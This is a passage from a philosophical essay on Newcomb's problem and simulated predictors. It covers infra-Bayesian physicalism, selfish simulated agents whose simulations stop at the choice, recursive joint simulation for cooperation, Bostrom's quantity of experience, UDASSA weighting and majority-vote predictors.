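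The formal version needs three ingredients.

- Γ is the set of *computational universes*. Each one assigns an output to every program. The agent doesn't know which is the actual one, because it can't run every program.
- Φ is the set of states the physical world might be in.
- Θ is a hypothesis about both together, including how the physical state depends on what programs output.

Θ is a set of probability distributions, including some whose probabilities add up to less than 1. The agent judges each policy by the worst case in the set. Using a set lets the agent be uncertain about a program's output without giving it any particular probability. Without that kind of uncertainty, Kosoy says, nearly every program would count as running, much as the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes.

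A function called the *bridge transform* then works out which facts about programs the physical world contains. It turns Θ into a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is the computational universe, *x* is the physical state and α is a set of computational universes that the physical world can't tell apart. If a program has the same output throughout α, the world has settled that output and is running the program. A distribution over triples belongs to the transformed belief exactly when

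1. *y* is a member of α in every triple that has positive probability; and
2. for every function *s* from Γ to Γ, if one replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*), deletes the triples in which *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then ignores α, the result belongs to Θ.

The second condition means that one could swap the actual computational universe for any other in α without contradicting the hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel work out the case of one program with two possible outputs. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the physical outcomes expected on each output, which measures how little the two distributions overlap. The probability that the program is *not* running is at most 1 − *d*. For example, suppose the predictor is right three times in four and the physical state consists only of the opaque box. The box is full with probability 0.75 if the agent's program outputs "one box" and 0.25 if it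 outputs "both", so *d* is 0.5 and the program is running with probability at least 0.5. This agrees with the earlier account of this predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate.

If the physical state also includes the agent's hand reaching for the boxes, *d* rises to 1, because the hand moves differently on each output. The program is then certainly running, but the criterion doesn't determine whether it is running in the agent's head, in the predictor's computer or in both. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Such an agent doesn't divide its credence between being real and being simulated. It chooses a policy for the program wherever that program runs, and Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends in problems like Newcomb's.

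The criterion also counts many more things as runs of a program than Chalmers's does. The contents of a recording or table, or the conclusion of a proof, depend on the program's output, so any of these can make the program count as running if the agent's hypothesis includes that dependence. Filan raised the case of a program that another agent reasons about without executing. Kosoy replied that the basic theory, without the search for one's own program, already handles predictors, and she doubted that physicalism added anything important there. Her reply is a fair answer about what the agent should choose, but the criterion still cannot distinguish going through a deliberation from knowing its result.

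The agent takes responsibility for what its program does after a certain history only if the program also runs in the world at every earlier stage of that history. Without this restriction, the agent could never trust its memory, since someone might be simulating it with false memories, and so it could learn nothing. A predictor's model that starts in front of the boxes meets the condition if it has the real agent's memories, because the real agent lived through the earlier stages, but not if its past is invented.

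The method assumes that the agent knows its own program, which is possible for a computer program but not for a person. It also seems to make what is running depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel point out that if a hypothesis includes some fact about a program's output, that fact automatically counts as present in the physical world. They suggest this may be less subjective than it looks, because an agent that has learned the fact is part of the world, and its memory now records the fact. For Chalmers, by contrast, whether a system runs a program never depends on what anyone knows about it.

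Another consequence is that the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that one isn't. However closely it examines the predictor's office, a finer description of the same atoms might reveal another computation. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can't usefully want a program *not* to run. Its preferences must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle: running more programs is never worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes an outcome worse.

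People don't seem to have preferences like that, since most can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of has some strange implication. For example, in the version of selfishness that Kosoy and Appel define, when an agent has several copies with different fates, only the best-off copy counts. A Dr. Evil who was selfish in this way could ignore the Philosophy Defense Force. If he refused to surrender, they would torture Dup, but the copy on the moon would still get to carry out his plans.

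## What follows when the simulation stops at the choice

A predictor needs to simulate the agent only until the simulated agent chooses, whatever makes a computer's activity count as a simulation of that agent. It can then switch the simulation off and fill the box. To save more computation, it could also skip most of the deliberation and simulate only the last minute before the choice.

An agent may feel that it can't be in a simulation that stops at the choice, because it expects to have dinner tonight. But the agent is then mixing a claim about where it might be with claims about what it will find out later and what it has to gain.

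### A short life

Suppose that after the simulated agent chooses, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to stop the simulation or run it for another forty years. The toss can't have affected anything the agent saw, remembered or thought while choosing. So if the agent couldn't rule out being in a simulation that would continue, it also couldn't rule out being in one that would stop.

Deciding in advance to switch the simulation off also makes no difference, unless the plan changes what the simulated agent experiences. Both agents may know of the plan and think "if I am simulated, I have a minute to live", but this doesn't tell either of them which one it is. Both expect to eat dinner later, and the simulated agent won't discover its mistake before choosing. Boltzmann brains also exist only for a moment, and cosmologists would not have worried about them if having a short future were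 enough to rule out being one.

If only conscious simulations count, a run that covers too little of the deliberation might contain no experience. How long the computer takes doesn't matter, because a fast machine could simulate ten minutes of thought in a millisecond. Whether a short run should get less weight than a long one is a separate question.

Aaronson required another instance of the agent to exist at least at the moment of choosing. He added that whenever you think about something relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thoughts are yours or the predictor's. On his account, someone who is unsure where she is while thinking about the boxes could become sure again when she thinks about something unrelated, such as lunch.

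### Outliving the choice

Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box and still exists a moment later. If it knows that the predictor stops simulations at the choice, it can conclude that it is real, because a simulated agent would not have reached this moment. It may then wish it had taken both boxes, since the predictor had already fixed the contents and taking both would have earned it another $1,000.

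Surviving the choice is weaker evidence of being real if some simulations continue past it. In the comments under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the post's author describes a simulated agent who chooses, finds that the boxes are fake and perhaps full of static, and only then ceases to exist. An agent facing that predictor has to look inside the box to tell whether it is simulated. Another predictor might stop nine in ten simulations at the choice and continue the tenth in convincing surroundings. An agent that began with a credence of 1/2 that it was simulated, and still exists after choosing, should lower that credence to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11.

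If every simulation stops at the choice, everyone who is there to look back on one-boxing will know that it cost them $1,000. The agent can foresee this regret, but that need not count against one-boxing. A man who buys life insurance for a year and is alive at the end of it always finds that the premium bought nothing. He could foresee this when he signed, and the policy was still sensible if he cared about his family.

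The regret becomes a problem for the predictor if the agent can still act on it. Suppose the predictor stops the simulation as soon as the simulated agent says "one box". The real agent says the same, notices that it still exists, and takes the second box as well, as CDT now recommends, so the prediction is wrong. To predict such an agent accurately, the predictor must run the simulation until the agent can no longer take the second box. The simulated agent will then also survive its announcement, so an agent that survives can't conclude from this that it is the real one.

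### What is left to choose for

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith works out what happens when the real and simulated agents each care only about themselves and the predictor shuts the simulation down right after the choice. The agent gives even credence to being real and being simulated, and is 99 per cent confident that both versions will take both boxes. If it is simulated, it gets nothing whatever it does. If it is real, there is a 1 per cent chance that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The expected payoffs are therefore

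one-boxing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

two-boxing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500.

Carlsmith compares this with an agent whose real and simulated versions both care only about the real one's money. If that agent is 99 per cent confident that both will take one box, one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505. The two agents get different advice because they care about different things, not because they start with different expectations about what they will do. For the selfish agent, two-boxing is worth more by $1,000 times its credence in being real, whatever else it expects. For the other agent, one-boxing keeps its usual advantage of $499,500.

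Both agents have a credence of 0.5 in being simulated. The shutdown leaves the selfish agent with nothing to gain for itself if it is simulated, but the agent is no more confident than before that it is real.

Dr. Evil had a selfish reason to surrender because the Philosophy Defense Force would keep Dup alive after the deadline, to reward or torture him. If the Force had planned to switch Dup off painlessly at the moment of decision, Dr. Evil would have been just as unsure whether he was Dup, but he would have had no selfish reason to surrender.

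A selfish simulated agent might still want to keep existing. If the simulation ends when it chooses, it has a reason to put off choosing, and so does a real agent who is unsure which one it is. The predictor can deal with this by setting a deadline, after which stalling gains nothing.

A selfish agent in the simulation might also count the real agent's million as its own, if it thinks it survives whenever someone with its memories carries on. The real agent will reach the choice in the same state in which the simulation stopped, and will continue from there. Stopping at the choice helps this argument, because a simulated agent that lived past it would have a life separate from the real agent's. But many people think survival also requires the later person's memories to come from the earlier person. The real agent's memories of deliberating come from its own deliberation, and it would have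 them even if the simulation had never run.

Without such a view, an agent that is about to end must choose for the sake of something outside itself, such as the charity that Neal mentions. Carlsmith argues that anyone who says a simulated agent *ought* to care about its real counterpart is objecting to the agent's values, not to two-boxing, and that decision theorists don't usually object to people's values. He grants that CDT can recommend one-boxing to agents who care about their counterparts, but asks what it can offer everyone else. CDT gives a selfish agent no reason to one-box if the simulation stops at the choice.

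### A simulation that begins at minute nine

Suppose the real agent has ten minutes to deliberate, with a clock on the wall. The predictor scanned the agent's brain yesterday and ran a simulation overnight, but only of the last minute. The simulated agent began at what seemed to be minute nine, with apparent memories of nine minutes of thought that match those the real agent will have. The real agent follows CDT, wants the money for charity and knows all of this.

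At minute five the agent is certain that it is real, because the simulation does not include minute five. At minute nine and a half, an agent that divides its credence equally is only half confident of being real, because the simulated agent saw the same clock and had the same apparent memories, including that of having been certain at minute five.

This loss of confidence is unusual because Bayes's rule never lowers a credence of 1, and the agent has neither forgotten anything nor seen anything it didn't expect. The agent loses confidence because its memory of minute five is no longer proof that the remembered minute happened to the agent itself. Dr. Evil's childhood memories likewise stopped being proof that the childhood was his once he knew about Dup.

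The agent can't get around this by writing "I am real" on its hand at minute five. If the predictor foresaw the note, the simulated hand had the same words on it, so the agent can't use them at minute nine and a half to tell whether it is real. If the predictor didn't foresee it, the note works like the writing on Carlsmith's wall, and the prediction will probably be wrong. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* points out that a simulation is perfect only if neither version knows which one it is. Here the simulation can be perfect for the last minute, but it includes nothing corresponding to what the agent knew at minute five.

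### Deciding too early

Suppose the agent can press a button, only at minute five, that locks in the choice of both boxes. At that point the agent knows it is real and the overnight simulation is over. It also foresees that by minute nine and a half it will be unsure where it is and will take one box, costing the charity $1,000. CDT therefore recommends pressing the button, and would recommend paying anything less than $1,000 to do so.

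But the predictor expected this, because the simulated agent began its minute seeming to remember that it had pressed the button, found its choice locked in, and took both boxes. The opaque box is therefore empty, and the charity gets $1,000. Without the button, both agents would have taken one box and the charity would have received $1,000,000. Merely resolving at minute five to take both boxes would have done no harm, because the agent would have dropped the resolution once it became unsure whether it was in the simulation.

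Cooper and colleagues note that the commitment an agent should make under CDT depends on when the agent commits and how the predictor makes its prediction. In this case, the recommended commitment changes twice.

| When | What the agent knows | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before yesterday's scan | The scan will detect any commitment | Commit to one box |
| Minute five | It is real, and the simulation is over | Commit to both boxes |
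| Minute nine and a half | It may be real or simulated | Take one box |

A reader called Robin had described part of this pattern in a comment on Aaronson's post. Just before the predictor gets its last data, you are better off being someone who will take one box, but when you choose, you are better off taking both. Aaronson answered that the problem is strange because it treats those two moments as identical. With a full simulation, an agent in front of the boxes can't tell whether the predictor has its last data yet. If the predictor simulates only the last minute, the two moments are separate again, because at minute five the agent knows that the prediction is finished.

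Such a predictor must also supply memories of the first nine minutes. If it gets them by simulating those minutes, it simulates minute five too and saves no effort. If it uses a shortcut, such as the rule that causal theorists press the button, then the agent makes its decisive choice in a part of the deliberation that the predictor didn't simulate. At minute five the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, because there is no simulation of that minute it could be in. An evidential theorist would not press the button, because pressing it would be bad news about what the simulated agent remembered.

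Shortcuts may also produce errors that an agent can exploit. Neal would tolerate a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after an accurate simulation, because such mistakes are unrelated to who is playing. But a predictor who guesses what the agent thought in the first nine minutes could easily miss an unusual argument that the agent thought of at minute three, and the agent would then have reason to doubt the prediction.

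The predictor can avoid most of the trouble with the button by not letting the agent know where the simulation starts. Suppose it simulates only the last minute 99 per cent of the time and all ten minutes otherwise. On average it simulates 1.09 minutes, about a ninth of the full deliberation. At minute five the agent now has a small credence that it is simulated, and at the original stakes this is enough for CDT to recommend not pressing the button, whether the agent uses halfing or thirding. The predictor can then easily use a shortcut to predict minute five, because a causal theorist who cares about the charity won't press it.

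### Simulations that stop at random

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use randomness in a similar way in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, a proposal for getting AI agents to cooperate. Two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and before they choose, a device simulates the pair of them and shows them the result. With a single simulation, it is as if they played the game twice and only the second round counted. Agents who see a result know that they are real, so nothing they do can influence the other's choice, and they still defect.

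Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, and the agents inside *their* simulation too. The nesting eventually ends because the device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of not running each further simulation. The pair at the bottom, who see no simulation, choose first. The pair above see what they did and choose next, and so on up to the real pair, who see the whole record and choose last. Only the real pair's choices have payoffs, and each simulated agent cares only about what its real counterpart receives, so its incentives are the same even if its simulation stops as soon as it has chosen.

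An agent who sees seven rounds on the screen knows that there are seven simulations below it, but not how many levels lie between it and reality. If *p* is the probability that the device runs a further simulation, its credence that it is *n* levels down should be

*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*),

whatever number of rounds it has seen. When *p* is 0.99, its credence in being real is 1 per cent. Thirding and one version of halfing agree on this, because however many simulations the device runs, at most one pair ever sees exactly seven rounds. The usual dispute about dividing credence arises only before an agent has seen the screen, when it has nothing to choose.

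Now suppose that both agents cooperate unless the record contains a defection, and defect if it does. Take the payoffs that Dorothea faced: 3 if both cooperate, 5 for defecting alone and 2 if both defect. An agent who sees only cooperation can expect 3 if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, everyone above it will see the defection and defect, so its real counterpart will get 2. The expected payoff of defecting is

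0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03,

so cooperating is better. With these payoffs it remains better as long as *p* is above 2/3.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs here as in an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts *p* times as much as the previous one. The lowest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Only the last round's payoffs count, but the players don't know which round is last. If we number the rounds from zero, round *k* is the last with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*), which is also its weight in the repeated game.

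Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to the device. If *p* is close enough to 1, the agents can sustain any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent could insist that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulated rounds is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would use the device only if everyone stood to gain, since each would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

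This gives a causal theorist a reason to cooperate that Carlsmith's twins didn't have. Neither twin saw what the other did, but here an agent's choice may appear on the other's screen. The reason still depends on what the agents value. Kovarik and colleagues point out that Elga's threat of torture would not move an agent that cares only about the real world, even if it was the one facing torture. The threat would move Carlsmith's selfish agent, but that agent would have no reason to care what its real counterpart received after its own simulation had stopped.

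The device also has to keep the agents from working out which level they are on. If everyone knows that it always runs three simulations, an agent who sees three rounds knows that it is real and defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either. A known maximum has the same effect on the prisoner's dilemma even if the device may stop earlier. For example, if it has an 80 per cent chance of running each of the first three simulations and never runs a fourth, the game is equivalent to four rounds with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, and the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Every real computer has a limit, so the device can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if the agents are unsure where the limit is.

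## How much weight a partial or redundant copy gets

Most of the calculations so far have counted each simulation as one location, with the same weight as the real agent. That is harder to justify if the predictor's hardware often fails, or if the predictor runs the same simulation three times or runs it a million times faster than a brain.

Set the real agent's weight at 1 and let *w* be the weight of the predictor's model. An agent who is sure that the model exists, and who divides its credence in proportion to weight, has a credence of

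*w* / (1 + *w*)

that it is the simulated agent. A weight of 1 gives the usual 1/2. CDT recommends one-boxing when *w* × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, so any weight above 1/1000 is enough. If the opaque box holds at most $1,500, the weight must be above 2/3.

These weights describe where the agent might be. They differ from the weights in Generalised Generalised Thirding, which an agent may set as high as it likes if it reduces the effect of its choice to match.

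### One experience or two

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same physical state, and either alone would produce a certain experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether together they produce two experiences that feel the same or one experience with two physical bases. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, running an identical simulation a second time adds no experience, so it is hard to see why the second run should add weight.

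Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no reason to object on the copy's behalf. Unification also implies that torturing someone causes no additional pain if a brain in the same state already exists elsewhere. Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any additional pain or pleasure.

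Bostrom's other main argument against counting identical experiences only once is about evidence. Measurements put the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake, but far more will measure 2.7 if that is the true temperature, so a reading of 2.7 is evidence for it. If identical experiences count only once, there are as many mistaken readings as correct ones, and a reading of 2.7 no longer supports either temperature. Bostrom also finds it odd that, on this view, a brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it has entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

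The only defender Bostrom could find of Unification, the view that two identical brains produce a single experience, was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps their matching parts, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. No single swap moves you, yet you finish at the opposite end from where you started, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is which, and that there can be two experiences throughout, one at each end, whichever brain we call yours.

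The argument from evidence is the most relevant to an agent facing a predictor, because it supports letting the number of copies affect credence. A defender of Unification could answer that we should count brains instead of experiences when we weigh evidence. Bostrom allows that such replies may exist, but thinks they would be less natural than accepting Duplication.

Unification doesn't clearly undermine the even split between the real and simulated agents, either. Bostrom points out that two people might share one experience, and Elga's principle divides credence between individuals, not experiences. But if Unification is the reason for giving repeated simulations no extra weight, tiny differences between them could change their weight enormously. Neal asks whether someone who counts two identical runs as one conscious being would count two if the colours in one run were very slightly different.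 A thousand identical simulations would then get no more weight than one, but slightly different wallpaper in each might give them a thousand times as much.

### How one experience becomes two

If Duplication is true, there must be some point at which one experience becomes two. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a suitable program would be conscious and imagines one running on a computer built of copper wires. He splits each wire lengthways in stages, first picturing a plane down the middle, then putting a thin sheet of insulation there, and finally moving the two halves far apart. He does the same to the computer's other parts and ends up with two computers running the same program.

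Bostrom concludes that the experience doubles when insulation is put between the two halves of each wire. Imagining a plane between the halves changes nothing, and moving the insulated halves apart only changes where they are. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the top half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the bottom half. Afterwards, each half would carry on separately if given different inputs. As in Chalmers's account of running a program, what the parts would do matters even if they never do it.

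This helps with another of Neal's questions, whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors contains two conscious beings. Bostrom describes a circuit in which each component has a duplicate, but the outputs of each pair join before reaching the next pair. Only single operations are duplicated, and a single operation is far too simple to produce an experience, so there is still only one experience. If the two paths stay separate for longer stretches, parts of the experience begin to occur twice. The experience is then partly duplicated, but there is not yet a fraction of an experience, because each repeated part has a full second copy.

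### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom uses unreliable hardware to argue for fractional copies. Suppose each component of a computer sometimes fails and then gives a random output. The computer will usually get a long calculation wrong, but occasionally it will go through exactly the right steps. If no component failed, it ran the program. If some failed but happened to give the right outputs, Bostrom thinks it only mimicked the program, because the mechanisms that should have produced those outputs weren't working.

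The difficult case is a computer whose components are inherently random. A gate might give the correct output with a probability of 0.99, with no underlying reliable mechanism that sometimes fails. Suppose a series of computers has less and less reliable gates, until the outputs of the last computer's gates have nothing to do with their inputs, and each computer happens to go through the right steps. The first computer runs the program, but the last does not. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability, and there is no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. He suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. One computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, and two imperfectly separated computers might produce 1.78.

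A change in the quantity of experience wouldn't feel like anything. Bostrom compares a fall from 1 unit of pain to 0.3 with a fall from two people in identical pain to one. He also uses the idea against Chalmers's argument about Dave and Joe. Joe's consciousness could fade as chips replace his neurons, because the quantity of his experience could fall while he still sees bright red and correctly believes that he does.

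Because the quality of the experience doesn't change, an agent can't use its experience to rule out being a fractional copy. If the weight equals the quantity, a simulation with 0.85 of an experience gets credence 0.85/1.85, or about 0.46, and a pair with 1.78 gets about 0.64. Bostrom gives no formula for turning the reliability of the gates into a number, but an agent at the original stakes only needs to know whether that number is above 0.001.

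### When the number is indeterminate

Bostrom considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether such a computer runs the program. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* that the number of conscious subjects could be a fraction, or could be indeterminate between several whole numbers. By a conscious subject they mean a bundle of experiences that occur together, like the warmth of tea and the taste of the cake dipped in it.

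Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine starting with a simple artificial system that is not conscious and improving it in tiny steps until it is. Unless everything is conscious or nothing is, either consciousness arrives all at once at some step, or at some stage the number of subjects isn't determinately zero or one. They think a sudden arrival is unlikely, since most theories base consciousness on processes that come in degrees. In global workspace theory, for example, a workspace might broadcast information to 85 per cent of the processes that could use it. Integrated information theory is an exception, since its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, but they find its sharp boundaries implausible.

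The same reasoning applies to larger numbers, as with an AI system made up of a computer in orbit and 200 robots on the ground. If the parts are connected enough, the system is plausibly one subject, and if they have very few connections, it is plausibly 201. In between, the number may be indeterminate, and calling it 101 would wrongly suggest a group of 101 ordinary individuals.

When the number of simulated agents is indeterminate, an agent can use a range of credences. If a predictor's system contains between 1 and 201 simulated agents, each with a weight of 1, the agent's credence in being simulated ranges from 1/2 to 201/202. Every value in that range is far above the threshold for one-boxing, provided the simulated agent's choice determines the forecast. If the number is indeterminate between 0 and 1, the credence ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the agent needs a further rule for choosing,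 as it did with Weatherson's widest range.

The agent may be able to rule out being a half-conscious simulation. Critics say it is impossible to imagine being half conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine it is contradictory, because there is no one determinate thing that it is like to be a borderline subject. If they are right, an agent who is definitely having a vivid experience seems to have evidence that a borderline subject lacks, and can conclude that it isn't one. Bostrom's fractional subjects have the full experience in a smaller quantity, so the agent can't use this evidence to rule out being one of them. Whether a half-conscious simulation gets half the usual weight or none may therefore depend on which account of it is right.

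Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that it isn't obvious why a system should contain 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They add that they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from anyone who shares their view that consciousness has a natural basis.

### Weighting by program length

Another way to assign weights combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption, and so avoids counting experiences. Hal Finney (2005) describes it in *UD + ASSA*. He and Wei Dai discussed it on an email list about theories in which everything possible exists.

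*Summary of UDASSA* explains both parts. The universal distribution describes the output of a computer that can run any program and is fed random ones. The *measure* of a pattern of information is the probability that the computer will output it. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of producing that program at random, so a pattern whose shortest program is *L* bits long has a measure of roughly 2 to the power −*L*. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment of experience as a random selection from all such moments, weighted by their measure.

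Finney expects the shortest program for an observer like us to have two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. The real and simulated agents live in the same universe, so only the second part can favour one over the other. If the simulated agent takes *k* more bits to find, its weight is

*w* = 2 to the power −*k*.

As with bridge hypotheses, CDT's advice switches to two-boxing at the tenth extra bit. Exact copies count separately, as they do under Duplication, so three simulations that are equally easy to find together have three times the weight of one.

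These weights can depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the size of the predictor's hardware. Suppose the shortest programs find objects by their coordinates, and the predictor's chip is a hundred times smaller than a brain in each direction. There are then a million times as many possible positions for the chip, so specifying the right one takes about 20 more bits. The simulation's weight falls to about one in a million, and CDT recommends two-boxing. If the predictor had run the same program on a machine the size of a brain, CDT would have recommended one-boxing. The result also depends on the programming language, as it did with bridge hypotheses.

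The proposal seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3, since these also have a measure. Finney answers that we should consider only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. That rules out a gene test as a location, but it doesn't make clear how similar a coarse model would have to be to count.

Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) reports a different problem, which Dai raised. The universal distribution gives zero probability to a device that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop. That is reasonable only for someone who is certain that no such device can exist. Dai had moved away from the view by 2007, when he gave his reasons in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, he calls it flawed but a possible stepping stone to a more general account of rationality. The problem with the device matters little in Newcomb's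 problem, because the agent is only comparing two places in an ordinary world. The dependence on size and programming language is more serious there, because it can change which boxes the agent should take.

### Speed and length

If weight depended on clock time, a simulation that completed ten minutes of deliberation in a millisecond would have a weight of 1/600,000, and CDT would recommend two-boxing. It would also recommend two-boxing for any other simulation that ran more than a thousand times faster than a brain.

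Neal gives the agent an even chance of being simulated, although his simulation runs faster than real life. He also mentions a predictor with a slow computer, who could in principle use a strong gravitational field to slow time for the real agent on the way to the boxes. If the computer took ten years to simulate ten minutes of thought, an agent who weighted by clock time would be more than 99.999 per cent confident of being simulated.

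Neither agent can feel how fast the computer is running, but that doesn't settle whether speed affects a copy's weight, since neither can feel how many copies there are either. The difference is that an extra copy adds another course of deliberation, while a slower computer adds nothing to the existing one. Slowing down a simulation of someone in pain would not make the pain feel longer to that person. Finney's approach fits this, because he divides experience into moments so short that the observer would notice no change within them. A fast run and a slow run of the same deliberation then contain the same number of moments.

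The length of the simulated experience can matter, but only if the agent doesn't know what stage it has reached. Suppose the real agent deliberates for ten minutes, the predictor simulates only the last of them, and the agent has no clock. If every minute feels the same, the agent could be in any of the ten real minutes or the one simulated minute. Weighting them equally gives a credence of 1/11 in being simulated. But when the agent chooses, it knows it is at the end. The real and simulated agents each reach that point once, so the credence is then 1/2. At the moment of choice, a short simulation therefore shouldn't get less weight just because it left out the earlier minutes.

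### Less weight or less probability

If the predictor's model is only roughly faithful, an agent might give the model a weight of one half as a possible location. Or it might think there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is a location with full weight and a 50 per cent chance that it isn't a location at all. With thirding, the agent's credence that it is in the model is 1/3 either way. With halfing, the weight of one half still gives 1/3, but the 50 per cent chance gives only 1/4, as it did when the predictor tossed a coin before simulating. At a prize of $2,500, that difference changes the advice from taking one box to taking both.

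The gap widens if the predictor runs many models of the same kind. If ten models each have a weight of one half, their total weight is 5, and the agent's credence that it is simulated is 5/6. But if one half is instead the probability that models of this kind are locations at all, either all ten are or none is. With halfing, the credence is then half of 10/11, or about 0.45, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.5.

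An agent that doubts whether a model is a location can also resolve the doubt by learning more. Suppose the opaque box holds at most $1,500 and the predictor runs one model, which has a 50 per cent chance of being a location. An agent who uses halfing should take both boxes. But if it could first learn that the model was a location, it would take one box, for an expected gain of $250. Finding out whether the model is a location is therefore worth up to $125. If the agent already knows that the model has a weight of one half, it has no reason to pay for more information.

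Low fidelity can reduce either the weight or the probability, depending on what is wrong with the model. Bostrom's fractions come from hardware that runs the program unreliably while the experience stays the same, which is a reason to reduce the weight. A coarse model leaves things out, such as the wind on the pier. Leaving out half of the agent's mind doesn't produce half a copy of the whole, so an agent who is unsure what the model lacks should reduce the probability instead.

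A model can also be unfaithful by choosing differently from the real agent. Neal considers an agent that can't tell whether it is the real agent or the model, when the two choices match with probability *R*. EDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by $999,000 × *R*, while under CDT the advantage is $499,500 whatever *R* is. Except in cases involving careless assistants, Neal doubts that *R* could be as low as 0.7 in a simulation good enough to leave the agent unsure which it is.

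### Three copies and a majority vote

A predictor who can't simulate people perfectly might simulate each person several times and go with the majority. Neal works through the case of three simulations. He assumes that the real and simulated agents all randomise independently, each taking one box with probability *p*. At least two of the three simulated agents take one box with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³,

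and this is the probability that the opaque box is full.

With equal weights, the agent's credence in being simulated is 3/4, higher than with a single simulation. But its vote matters only if the other two simulated agents disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is therefore

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

If the agent is certain that the others will all take one box, the first term is zero, because a simulated agent who took both boxes would be outvoted two to one and the box would still be full. One-boxing is then worth $250 less than two-boxing, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even though the agent thinks it is probably simulated.

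The advantage is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000, which holds for two policies. One is to take one box with probability 0.999833. This is the best policy, worth eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal thinks that even a gain this small refutes the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must make the same choice. The policy is also stable, since an agent who expected a slightly higher or lower *p* would have a reason to move back towards it.

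The other solution is to take one box with probability 0.000167. This is the worst policy available, worth about eight cents less than always taking both boxes. The ratifiability theorem of Cooper and colleagues covers it because the expected payoff has zero slope there, as it does at the best policy. But it is unstable, because an agent who expects to one-box slightly more often has a reason to do so more often still.

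Always taking both boxes is also ratifiable. If everyone is certain to take both, no single vote can fill the box, and an agent who expects this will leave with $1,000. But the agent has to be very sure that the copies will take both. If it thinks each copy has one chance in a thousand of taking one box, one-boxing has an expected payoff about $1,250 higher.

More copies make the problem worse. Suppose the agent expects each copy to take one box 99 per cent of the time.

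| Simulations | Credence in being simulated | Chance that one vote decides the result | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% | $499,500 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.98% | $14,600 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.059% | $323 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.0019% | −$108 |

With seven simulations, the agent is almost 90 per cent sure that it is simulated, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. This advice is defensible. An occasional vote for both boxes rarely changes the majority of seven, so the best policy is now to take one box about 98 per cent of the time rather than always, which is worth roughly $15 more. The greater danger is that an agent who starts out expecting to take both boxes will get stuck doing so. With three simulations, this happens only if it is more than 99.98 per cent sure of taking both, but with seven it happens if it is more than about 98 per cent sure. Many committed causal theorists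 would be that sure, and Neal's proposal would give them no reason to change their minds.

The timing of the predictor's majority vote also matters. A computer could perform every operation three times and keep the majority result at each step. By Bostrom's reasoning about joined circuits, it would be running one simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box, so the expected payoff from one-boxing would be $499,500 higher than from two-boxing. If the three runs stay separate until the end, they are three simulations, and each supplies only one of the three votes.

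CDT counts only what each run causes, and tampering with one of the three separate computers would leave the other two unaffected. So CDT does not treat all three votes as effects of one run's choice, even though someone who accepts Unification might say that the identical runs share one deliberation and a single choice decides every vote. If the predictor picks one of the three copies at random and follows its choice instead of counting votes, each copy has a one in three chance of determining the prediction. One-boxing is then ahead by $249,750, whatever the agent expects the other copies to do.
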